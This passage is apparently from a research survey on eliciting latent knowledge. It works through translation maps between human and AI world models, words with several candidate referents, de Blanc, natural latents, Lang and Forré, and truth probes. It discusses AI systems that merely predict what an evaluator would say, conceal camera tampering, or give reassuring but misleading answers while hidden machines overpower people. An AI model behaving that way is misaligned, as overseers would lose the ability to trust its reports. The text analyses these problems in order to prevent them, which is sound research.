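The AI's model has the same structure, with its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′. The two models share Ω because the human and the AI watch the same camera feed.

Human language is easy to interpret in the human's model. A function called Answer takes a question and a probability distribution over human histories and returns a reply. Asked whether there is a cat in the room, it might reply that there was one until recently but it has probably left. An ideal human who sees an observation ω works out which histories could have produced it, and how probable each is, and then applies Answer:

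HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

We want the AI to use its own understanding of what happened. For this it needs a translation map, c, which takes each history in S′ to a history in S. The map might group small parts into objects, or sort plants into the kinds that people recognise. The AI works out what probably happened in its own terms, translates the result and only then applies Answer:

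IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The translation usually loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's does not, the translation leaves out which bacteria live where, so their effects look random to the human.

### The cat on the screen

Suppose a video shows a cat in a room. The human expects one video in ten to show a real cat, and one in 10,000 to show an empty room with a hacker's picture of a cat. The odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 that the cat is real, so HumanAnswer is "yes".

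The video also has a faint flicker. The human's model treats this as noise that is equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change the odds. In the AI's model, the hacker's equipment always causes the flicker, and a normal recording has it only one time in a million. The AI starts from the same odds and ends up with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the room is empty, so IntendedAnswer is "no".

The human has no trouble understanding that answer, because hacked cameras exist in the human's model too. The map c takes the AI's real-cat history to the human's real-cat history, and its hacked-camera history to the human's hacked-camera history. But a system could also use an indirect map, which Christiano calls c\*:

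c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

This map first computes what the camera would show, then what a human would conclude from it. It assigns a real cat to both of the AI's histories.

Christiano noticed that c\* behaves strangely when a history changes slightly. If the hacker's picture became just bad enough for a person to notice, c\* would switch from "real cat" to "hacked camera", while c would give "hacked camera" in both cases. He hoped to use this difference to train systems to use c. This required knowing which histories in the AI's model are close to each other, and he found no good way to tell without relying on c\* again.

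### Why training might favour the prediction

IntendedAnswer corresponds to the direct translator and HumanAnswer to the human simulator. Both get the same score when people label every training case correctly, so something other than the score has to determine which one the system learns.

Christiano worried that simplicity would favor HumanAnswer. It requires the human's model but not c, and that model may be fairly simple because people learned it partly by looking for simple ideas that predict well. There is no similar reason to expect c to be simple. Christiano called this argument shaky, though, and thought c might turn out to be simple.

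Christiano and colleagues later restated the problem in their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They describe both world models as *Bayes nets*, networks of variables with probabilities that link each variable to those that influence it. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The AI's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is what is at that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match.

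The report gives another reason to doubt that simplicity will favour the honest system. The human's net stays the same size however large the AI's becomes, but translating between the two can become more complicated. An AI that represents molecules needs a longer translation than one that represents rigid bodies, and an AI that represents fields may need an even longer translation. Mistakes in the training answers also favour a human simulator, which can learn to repeat them and so score better than an honest system.

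Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a case where it fails. In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the video, so the labels contain facts that other viewers miss. But a system trained on these labels could still learn to predict what a very careful person would conclude, and it would fail when the tampering used physics that no person understands. Another proposal is to find the best predictive model that people can use and have them adopt it. Christiano and colleagues object that this model might contain no variable for diamonds, or might keep the label but change what it stands for. The second could be worse because people might not notice the change.

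ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favor direct translators over human simulators by rewarding systems whose answers vary more. If two different events would produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answer about both, while a direct translator can tell them apart. But a dishonest system could earn this reward by adding random variation to its answers.

### From one map to a set of maps

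All of this assumes that there is one correct map and that the difficulty is getting a system to use it. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says explicitly that both nets reflect the same underlying reality and that there is a way to map between them. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't say precisely what the map should do, or even why it should exist. Intuitively, they think it combines a link from the AI's model to the world with a link from the world to the human's model.

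The second link causes trouble if a human word could refer to more than one thing. An example in the report comes close to this problem. It concerns *miasma*, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Suppose the overseers believe that miasma causes flu, but the AI's model contains viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, they want it to say that miasma was not to blame. This treats "miasma" as a name for whatever normally makes people fall ill together. Someone who thinks the word can only mean bad air would say that there was no miasma in either case. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy here and regard finding the right answer as a problem for philosophy rather than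 machine learning.

Neither Field nor Christiano proposes the following construction, but it combines their ideas. Replace the single map c with a set C of acceptable maps. Each map chooses one candidate for every human term, so it gives a reading of every question at once. An acceptable map has to meet two conditions:

1. In familiar cases, like those in which people learned and used the words, it gives the answers that well-informed people would give.
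2. What it chooses for each term is something that human usage gives a claim to that term.

A term that partially denotes several things then corresponds to a set C of maps that agree on familiar cases and can disagree on new ones. A question q is determinate in a state s′ of the AI's model if Answer(q, c(s′)) is the same for every c in C. This is Field's rule applied to maps.

The second condition excludes c\*. Although c\* agrees with c on familiar cases and disagrees about the hacked camera, "Is there a cat in the room?" isn't indeterminate, because nobody uses "cat" to mean whatever would look like a cat on video. So if two systems give different answers, a developer can't conclude that the question has two readings, because one of the systems may be wrong.

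### The bag under two maps

Suppose each of the three wax blocks weighs 100 grams, and the AI represents each block as 1,000 small parts. The AI also records how strongly neighbouring parts hold together, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the bag gets warm, the strength is 1 within each block and 0 between blocks. Afterwards, it is 0.8 where two of the blocks have joined.

The first map, c₁, counts parts as one object as long as links stronger than 0.5 connect them. The second, c₂, keeps the parts grouped as they were at packing. The two maps agree on every bag in which nothing has melted or broken.

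| Question | Cold bag, both maps | Warm bag, c₁ | Warm bag, c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects are there? | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| What is their average weight? | 100 g | 150 g | 100 g |
| What is their total weight? | 300 g | 300 g | 300 g |
| Does any object weigh over 120 g? | No | Yes | No |
| Does any object weigh over 250 g? | No | No | No |

If a system took the number of objects from c₁ and their average weight from c₂, it would imply that the wax weighs 200 grams in total, which is false on both maps.

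Neither map produces a history the human would have predicted. Under c₁, three rigid objects go into a closed bag and two come out. Under c₂, there are still three, but two of them stay together when someone shakes the bag, though no glue or string holds them.

There are also more than two acceptable maps. How firmly parts must hold together to make one object is vague, so c₁ is a family of maps with different thresholds for link strength. A map that required links stronger than 0.9 would count the joined blocks separately and give the answer "three".

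Ignorance and indeterminacy can also occur together. Suppose the wax is in a lead-lined bag, and the AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it has melted. The probability that the bag holds three objects is 30 per cent under c₁ and 100 per cent under c₂. Averaging these would give 65 per cent, but the average would be meaningful only if there were an even chance that c₁ is the one correct map.

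### Many interpretations fit the same answers

A developer has to find an acceptable map by training, but one response to the ELK report uses logic to argue that correct training answers don't identify it. In logic, an *interpretation* of a language assigns things to its words. Here, it assigns features of the AI's network to the teacher's words, and the aim of training is to find an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true. There may be many, including some in which "diamond" stands for the network's representation of eggs. Such an interpretation is more likely to exist when the network is larger and there are fewer answers.

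A tiny network with four units that can each be on or off has 16 possible states. Suppose the teacher has said whether the diamond is in the room for ten of those states. Each of the other six could be a "yes" or a "no", so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit all the teacher's answers. With one more answer there would still be 32.

The objection applies more generally, because a theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. A system could therefore predict what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation of the network that makes it true. Its answers would be true under that interpretation but no more useful than a prediction of the teacher.

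More training answers and a preference for simple rules would eliminate many of the strange interpretations. Eggs and diamonds rarely behave in exactly the same way, so a system that confused them would eventually make a mistake. These measures don't help against a system that predicts the teacher's answers, because it would fit any further answers the teacher gives. The response therefore recommends training on the judgements of experts who study the network's internals, and tracking how the network's terms develop during training.

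The causal theory of reference suggests another restriction. When someone says "diamond", we could require the system to use the feature of its network that responds to diamonds and helps it predict what they do. Christiano and colleagues use a similar test for whether a model knows a fact. They look for a feature that reliably correlates with the fact and improves the model's performance because of that correlation. This rules out the egg case, but it doesn't decide the wax case, where both features correlate with something real and help with prediction. The AI needs the links between parts to predict what will fall out of the bag, and it may also need the original groups to predict where each dye or scent will be.

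### What a finite set of answers can settle

Another argument starts by supposing that someone has a reliable method for finding the right interpretation from a limited set of easy cases that people can label correctly. The method never produces a system that answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although the system may wrongly answer "no". The system also correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

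Someone could apply this method repeatedly. Every new "yes" is correct, so it can become a training answer for the next round, which finds at least one more. The process can stop only when there are none left to find. If the method always works, and if developers can keep finding predictive models that contain the necessary information, a few answers about diamonds would eventually settle every case, however strange.

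According to the argument, this is hard to believe, because extending a word to a new case often depends on what people want. The organisers of a paragliding event had to distinguish licensed from unlicensed pilots, and then an experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. They could have classified the pilot in several ways, and the right choice depended on why they were checking licences. A list of earlier pilots labelled "licensed" or "unlicensed" would not contain that information.

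In another of their examples, surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work normally, but it can't digest ordinary food and soon starves. Is the dog healthy after the operation? A mirror-image diamond, though, is as good as the original. A system would need information about what people care about in dogs and diamonds to determine that the change matters only for the dog.

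This argument does not prove that the method is impossible. The paper reports finding no formal contradiction, and it does not show that the repeated process would ever reach every case. Critics replied that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers and then moves to cases where the question is unclear. A reliable system could answer "ambiguous" in those cases, and a planner could avoid them.

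The set of maps supports this reply. If "yes" means "yes on every acceptable map", the process can continue through all the determinate cases and stop at the others, without ever deciding whether the melted bag holds three objects. But the system still has to know where to stop, and it can't learn that from cold bags. Similarly, if the labelled dogs were all either well in every respect or clearly ill, the labels can't show whether "healthy" also requires being able to live on the food that exists. The paper similarly argues that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value.

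### Events that matter through their consequences

Christiano at first expected severe problems from facts that the human's model leaves out. In his main example, an AI's plan involves building tiny machines that nobody has a concept for. When the plan is translated into the human's model, people seem to be in charge. But the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of such machines decide what happens next.

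He came to think that this is probably not a serious problem in itself, because events we can't understand matter only if they have consequences we can understand. If the machines injure people, the AI can report the injuries without explaining the machines. If people stay safe and can think clearly, they can learn about the machines later and decide what to do. His argument assumes that people have AI help as capable as the AI they need to worry about.

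Machines that affect how people think are the harder case. Christiano imagines them slightly changing events in the brain that look random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. He argues that the AI can report that these supposedly random events tend to lead to more paperclips, even if it can't explain how. If the AI planned the effect, or knows enough to prevent it, it must have represented the connection in some way.

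Without the AI's help, people might not notice the bias. Suppose someone makes 100 choices that would normally be like coin tosses, and the machines raise the chance of one option from 50 to 52 per cent. On average, that option would be chosen two more times, but chance alone typically shifts the count by about five. Over 10,000 choices, the expected difference is 200 and the typical variation is 50, so the bias would be easy to detect if someone recorded the right choices and knew what to count.

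Christiano and colleagues are more cautious about what their own approach can detect. It is meant to catch machines that have replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers capital cities, since it would then be wrong to say that he answers "Paris" because he learned it at school. It is not meant to catch tiny machines that influence a neuron and so lead him to pick the number 7. They would accept "chance" as the explanation for that choice, because people have no better one anyway. To deal with subtle manipulation, they suggest comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the person now. If the person comes to love paperclips in only one of them, that future is suspicious. They call this their best guess and say it needs much more work.

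The argument also depends on the AI's model containing the consequence. *Is ELK enough?* considers a plan in which one AI builds a second AI that might later put people into a simulated world. To save effort, the first AI might predict what those people will see by reusing its model of ordinary rooms and diamonds. It might then have no variable for whether they are in a simulation, and a faithful translator could plausibly answer that they are not. A question about an earlier step, such as whether the plan creates an AI that could tamper with the sensors, might reveal the problem, but someone would have to think to ask it.

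Words for consequences can also have several candidate meanings. "Are we in control?" could mean "Do our decisions determine what happens?" or "Do we make those decisions without anyone secretly steering us?" In ordinary life, people who can carry out their decisions usually made those decisions themselves, so the difference rarely matters. With the tiny machines, the answer is "yes" on the first reading and "no" on the second. If the system uses only the first reading, the overseer gets a reassuring answer in the situation she was worried about.

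Something similar happened to "alive". Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function nearly always stopped within minutes of each other. Ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors had to decide whether such patients were dead. This fits the ELK report's claim that something has already gone wrong by the time it is unclear whether people are alive. But an unclear case is a useful warning only if the overseer hears about it. If a system answered "alive" in every unclear case, the overseer would miss the warning, even if each answer were true on one reading of the word.

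### What the impossibility result proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains the strongest formal result about training systems to answer honestly. The paper describes a system's surroundings with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables that shows what affects what and marks the system's decisions and rewards. In one example, a system sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers can't observe the sunshine either, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

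They define an answer as *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it gives the value the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful. They prove that, under certain conditions, the difference disappears for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Developers who reward true answers then also reward honesty, at least during training.

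The impossibility theorem is about what happens afterwards. It uses an *evaluator*, the person or process that judges the system's answers, and the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in other situations.
2. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's judgement therefore both do as well as possible in training.
3. The training method has no preference between systems that do equally well in training.
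4. So it may produce the one that predicts the evaluator, which will repeat the evaluator's mistakes later.

An engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss a subtle fault in a harder one. Training on the correct labels doesn't determine whether a system will report the fault or say what the engineer would have said.

The theorem shows that the wrong system *may* result, but not how likely that is. It also depends heavily on the third step. Actual training methods do favor some systems over others, such as simpler ones, and developers can steer training toward the systems they want or examine a system's internal workings. The result shows that feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty without help of this kind. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system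 that performs optimally will predict the evaluator rather than answer honestly.

Both results assume that the system and the developers use the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues say that this sets aside the problems of ontology mismatch and reference. They say these problems might make it hard even to define the task, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the system's model.

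The lead-lined bag shows a related difficulty, in which the question matches more than one variable. The AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the wax has melted. If "objects" refers to things that move together, the most probable number is two, so "two" is the honest answer. If it refers to things that went in together, the honest answer is "three". The definition of honesty doesn't determine which variable to use.

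Training only on cold bags also leaves two rules with perfect scores, as in the proof, but neither rule would make the system dishonest. A better evaluator could catch the fault in the program, but even a perfect one could not mark "two" or "three" as wrong until people decided what they meant by "object".

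## When one world model can be translated into another

A system can use a good translation map only if one exists, and an overseer who can't read the system's world model can't directly check whether one does. Several researchers have worked out, for simple kinds of models, when one model can be translated into another. Their methods can be tried on the wax example, though none of them was writing about words with several candidate referents.

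### Matching states by how they behave

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks how an AI system can keep its goal through an ontology shift. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer clear what its goal requires.

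De Blanc's solution is to match the states of the two models. Each model has a finite number of states. At every step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The two models have the same actions and sensor readings but can have different states.

The method looks for a map f from new states to old ones and a map g from old states to new ones. Both maps can be probabilistic, so f might send a new state to either of two old states with equal probability. The agent can predict an action's effect directly in the new model, or it can translate its state into the old model with f, predict the result there, and translate back with g. In a good match, both routes give nearly the same prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree on sensor readings.

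To measure how far two predictions differ, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q). It is zero if Q matches P exactly, and it grows as Q gives less probability to things that P makes likely. The best maps are those that minimise

D(T<sub>new</sub> ‖ g T<sub>old</sub> f) + D(T<sub>old</sub> ‖ f T<sub>new</sub> g) + D(S<sub>new</sub> ‖ S<sub>old</sub> f) + D(S<sub>old</sub> ‖ S<sub>new</sub> g)

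where T contains the probabilities of moving between states, S contains those of the sensor readings, and the first two terms are added up over all actions. (The formula in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, but the matrices would then have the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total. It got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

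| New square | Old square under f | Steps to the right end, new model | Steps to the right end after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 2 | 1.5 on average |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The right end of one model maps to the right end of the other, so the agent keeps the goal most people would expect. De Blanc also points out that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the ends, but the new middle square returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time.

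De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc". It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would need too much computation. It also can't yet handle an agent whose sensors change, or two models that divide time into steps of different lengths. He presented it as a way to get others working on the problem.

### Carrying over a question instead of a goal

De Blanc's map can also translate questions. To answer "Are you in square 3?" in the old sense, the agent applies f to its current state and checks whether the result is old square 3. If it is in the new middle square, the answer is "yes" with a probability of about 50 per cent.

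That number is good enough for a goal. An agent that wanted to be in old square 3 would value the middle square at about a half and new square 4 at 1, so it would go to new square 4. But "50 per cent" would be as misleading an answer as a probability was for the wax, because the agent knows exactly where it is. It would be better to use a set of maps, one sending the middle square to old square 2 and another sending it to old square 3, so that the question has no determinate answer.

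Translating the state can also lose an answer that the new model already has. In the new model, the right end is two steps from the middle square. "Step" and "right end" still apply in that model, but an agent that translates its state first will answer "one", "two" or "one and a half". The agent should translate the words of the question where it can, and translate its state only if the question is about the old squares themselves.

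Another difference is that de Blanc wants the match to depend only on the structure of the models, not on what anyone calls the states. Suppose the old model has one state for a real diamond in a safe and another for a perfect fake, and the two states behave exactly the same under every action and sensor. Swapping them leaves the total unchanged, so the method gives no way to tell which is which. Someone who asks whether the diamond is real needs the label, which has to come from how people use the word.

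### Concepts that another model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be sure that another agent's model contains her concept, without knowing what else is in it. A *latent variable*, or latent, is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Alice and Bob each have a model that explains two observations, X₁ and X₂. The result uses three conditions:

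- *Agreement*: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once the value of the latent is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. The latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- *Redundancy*: the value of the latent can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent is *natural* if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose agreement holds and both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

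The "if" part holds because anything that can be worked out from each observation alone is shared by both. Bob's latent accounts for everything the observations share, so it must contain this too. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if it can be worked out from X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's latent must also be something that can be worked out from X₂.

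If Alice is the overseer and Bob is the AI system, the theorem gives a condition under which a translation map exists for one of her concepts. It doesn't help her find the map or make the system use it. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to work out which words stand for which natural latents.

One of their examples is the temperature of a gas. One can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and portions that are far enough apart have almost nothing else in common. An old theory's temperature should therefore reappear in any new theory that explains the same observations, which supports Norton's view that "temperature" kept its referent.

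### A coin and half a bit

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in *bits* how far they are from holding. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a known outcome has none. In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

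The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches have nothing else in common. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, both batches will almost certainly have a majority of heads. If it lands heads 51 per cent of the time, each batch has a majority of heads only about 73 per cent of the time, so the two may well differ. Someone who has seen the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, averaged over all possible biases. According to the theorem, an agent that represents only the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

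Two posts from 2026 work out how close a latent can come to being natural. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows how easily the exact version fails. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a light that is on or off. Bob's light matches Alice's, except that one time in a hundred a fair coin toss decides whether his is on. The lights still share 0.955 bits of information, but nothing informative remains that both Alice and Bob can work out with certainty.

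*approximate natural latents have exact prices* measures how much information one observer's data leaves out. If Alice and Bob each see their own long series of rolls of a biased die, Bob's rolls double the data for estimating the bias, which adds about half a bit of information however many rolls Alice has seen. For normally distributed observations, the post also shows that a latent can be easier to infer from one observer's data if it is allowed to leave some of the connection between the observations unexplained. But even the best compromise leaves errors of up to about a fifth of a bit when the observations are very similar.

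Half a bit can matter very little. After 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin, Alice's estimate of the bias has a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, and adding Bob's 1,000 flips would reduce it to 1.1. After a million flips each, the same half bit reduces the error from 0.05 points to 0.035. It also matters less for a coarse question such as "Does this coin favour heads?", which both observers usually answer the same way although their exact estimates differ. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests that this may be part of why minds use discrete symbols. Norton's sparse spaces have the same advantage, because the candidates are far enough apart that a small error doesn't lead a speaker to the wrong one.

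### Natural latents and words with two candidates

The choice of observations X₁ and X₂ determines whether the conditions rule out a word with two candidates. Suppose half the bags contain two blocks of wax and the other half contain three. In one of every hundred three-block bags, two blocks melt together. Let X₁ be the number of blocks on the packing list and X₂ the number of pieces that fall out.

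Both numbers are candidates for the number of objects, and both nearly pass the test. Each satisfies mediation, and knowing one leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the other on average. The theorem then implies that each is nearly a function of the other, so by this measure they are practically the same concept. But the average is small only because melting is rare. If every three-block bag melted, two pieces would always fall out, and counting them would give no information about how many blocks went in. The average error can therefore be low even when the two numbers always disagree in exactly the bags where the question has no determinate answer.

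Each candidate can pass on its own with other observations. If someone tips the bag out twice, the number of pieces that move together is the same both times. If each block has its own dye, both the packing list and a chemical test of the wax show how many went in. The theorem doesn't determine which pair of observations to use. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents have already agreed on a pair, which in the wax example is much the same as agreeing on what to count.

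Sometimes the choice of observations favours one candidate. Suppose an unknown particle crosses a laboratory twice, at 0.6c and then at 0.8c. Its proper mass is the same each time, but its relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass on the first crossing and about 1.67 times on the second. If the two speeds are unrelated, the second crossing alone doesn't determine the first relativistic mass, so only proper mass is natural over the pair. This doesn't settle what Newton's word "mass" denoted, because both quantities would have counted as natural at the speeds he could study.

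*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from a similar puzzle about colour. Redness may be natural over the parts of a marker and also over the parts of a car, but that alone doesn't make the marker's redness and the car's redness the same property.

### Feedback from people who misjudge what they see

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start with what people want rather than with what exists. They suppose that an evaluator scores an AI system's behaviour by its *features*, such as how simple a program is or whether it has a security hole. The score is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by the weight she gives it. But she scores the features she believes are present, and she may be wrong. A developer who knows what she believed can sometimes still work out her weights.

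Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a valid program and takes off 10 for a security hole, but misses the hole in one program and gives it 5. If she never notices a hole in any program she scores, her feedback is compatible with any weight for holes, including a positive one, and a system trained on it could learn to put holes in its programs. If she notices a hole in another valid program and gives it −5, a developer who knows she missed the first hole can work out that a hole takes off 10 points and correct the first program's score to −5. Without the second score, a developer who wrongly assumed she had seen the first hole would have concluded that holes don't affect the score.

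Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

V is the set of weights that are possible given what the developer already knows, and ker E is the set of changes to the weights that would leave all the feedback the same. Λ maps those changes to changes in the scores of the system's actual behaviour. If the result is always zero, the feedback determines the correct score for everything the system might do. This holds if the features of any possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the feature combinations the evaluator has believed she saw. She can make mistakes, but she must sometimes believe that each relevant feature is present.

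This partly avoids the problem that Friedl and colleagues illustrated with sunshine, which the developers can't observe and so can't give direct feedback on. In Lang and Forré's example, the evaluator can't see the hole in the first program, but her reaction to the second shows how to score it.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of an evaluator's features. Lang and Forré propose using an AI model's internal features instead, provided that a *linear ontology translation* exists. This is a function that calculates each human feature as a weighted sum of the AI's features, with the same weights for every possible behaviour. It must also convert the AI's representation of the evaluator's beliefs into her actual beliefs. If such a function exists, even if nobody has written it down, and the AI's features leave no ambiguity, the evaluator's feedback is enough to determine the correct scores.

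The part about beliefs is the most speculative, as Lang and Forré acknowledge. It would require a version of the AI model that misses whatever the evaluator misses. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, using an earlier, less capable version, or starting with tasks where the model can't learn more from the observations than a person can.

Unlike the test for natural latents, this method can show that a word has split. Suppose a customs officer deducts one point per object, and the AI has one feature for the number of pieces that move together and another for the number that were put in the bag. In cold bags the two counts are always equal, so the feedback determines only that their weights add up to −1. The warm bag has two pieces by the first count and three by the second, so its score could be −2, −3 or something in between. The ambiguity is therefore not zero,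 and it concerns exactly the difference between the two counts.

Showing the officer a warm bag and explaining what happened would remove the ambiguity. If he gives it −2, he cares about the pieces that move together. But like the packer, he may have decided this only when he learned about the lump.

### What a real ontology shift could break

| | de Blanc | Wentworth and Lorell | Lang and Forré |
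|---|---|---|---|
| Shared observations | The same actions and sensor readings | The same two observations | Not needed, but someone must model what the evaluator believes |
| Agreement in prediction | Not needed | Exact | Not needed |
| Linearity | Not needed | Not needed | Human features must be weighted sums of the AI's features, and scores must be weighted sums of human features |

Ontology shifts often come with new instruments. If the agent in the corridor gets a sensor that measures distance, the old model has no probabilities for the new readings, so de Blanc's method can't compare them. Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to share only two observations, which can be a small part of what each agent sees. But the redundancy condition is hard to meet when someone may have tampered with a sensor. If a thief may have put a picture in front of the camera, an agent can't tell from the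 video alone whether a diamond is in the room, so the diamond's presence is not a natural latent for that video.

The assumption that the human and the AI agree in their predictions is harder to defend, since people want an AI system's help partly because it predicts better than they do. In Christiano's example of the cat on the screen, the human and the AI disagree about when the video will flicker, and the flicker reveals that the camera was hacked. The theorem would have to rely on observations they agree about.

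Close agreement between two agents' predictions does not guarantee that their models can be translated either. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, two agents model a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is as much evidence as correctly calling 50 fair coin tosses. But the first agent's natural latent contains the whole message, while the second's contains nothing.

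The post offers a partial repair by constructing the latents in a particular way. The two latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. The post later proves a more general version, whose bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

Some commenters doubt that this sensitivity is a fault. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how a field divides up its subject, so a little evidence sometimes should cause an ontology shift. Another commenter suggests that a realistic agent would keep both models of the channel, each with its own latents, and try to find out which is right. That works for the channel because one of the models is wrong, but no evidence would rule out either count of the wax.

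De Blanc's method has the opposite weakness. It always produces the closest match it can find, even between models that have little in common. A large remaining total would suggest a poor match, but de Blanc doesn't say how large is too large.

A linear translation can fail even at counting. Suppose a bag holds three blocks that can stick together, and the AI's only features for it are the three possible links between blocks, each present or absent. With no links there are three pieces, and with any one link there are two. The only weighted sum that gives these answers starts at three and subtracts one for each link. If all three links are present, there is one piece, but the sum gives zero. Lang and Forré assume a very capable AI model, which might well have a separate feature for the number of pieces. A linear translation could then copy that number, but it would need another feature for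 the number of blocks that went in.

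## What studies of current AI systems show

Lang and Forré's method works only if an AI model has internal features that can be translated into human ones. The report on eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the model represents whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers can partly test such assumptions if they have access to a model's internals, by examining the numbers it computes while processing a sentence.

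### Looking for "true", "false" and "neither"

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Researchers often look for a concept in the activations by fitting a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of these numbers. For truth, for example, they choose weights that make the sum high for true statements and low for false ones, then test the probe on new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers speak of a model's "truth direction".

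Most truth probes put "true" and "false" at opposite ends of one line, which leaves no separate place for statements that are neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked for such a place in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used simple statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France" (true) and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" (false). For "neither", they made up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They fitted a separate probe for each of the three groups and then combined the probes.

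The two-way probes often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false. The three-way probe did better, and it also worked better on subjects it was not fitted to. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. A measure that would be close to 1 if they lay on a single line, and cannot exceed 2, averaged 1.93.

The sentence about Staakess differs from the question about the wax, however. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as too little support in the model's knowledge for either the statement or its negation. This definition covers both a town that doesn't exist and a real town the model has never read about. It doesn't cover the question about the wax, where no information is missing. So a model could have a clear signal for missing knowledge but none for a question with two readings.

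*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily such judgements change. Its 21 models were asked about true statements, then asked again with 100 "neither" statements placed before each question. After reading about made-up cities, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After reading about fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, it stopped accepting 27 per cent. In a parallel test with probes, the typical rate was below 8 per cent for every subject.

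In the probe test, the researchers relabelled some of the "neither" statements as true and fitted the probe again to the same activations. The low rates show that a probe can still recognise most true statements after this relabelling. Because the models had not read anything new, the test can't tell us whether a model's internal states stay the same when it reads 100 made-up facts and its answers change.

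### When the truth signal moves

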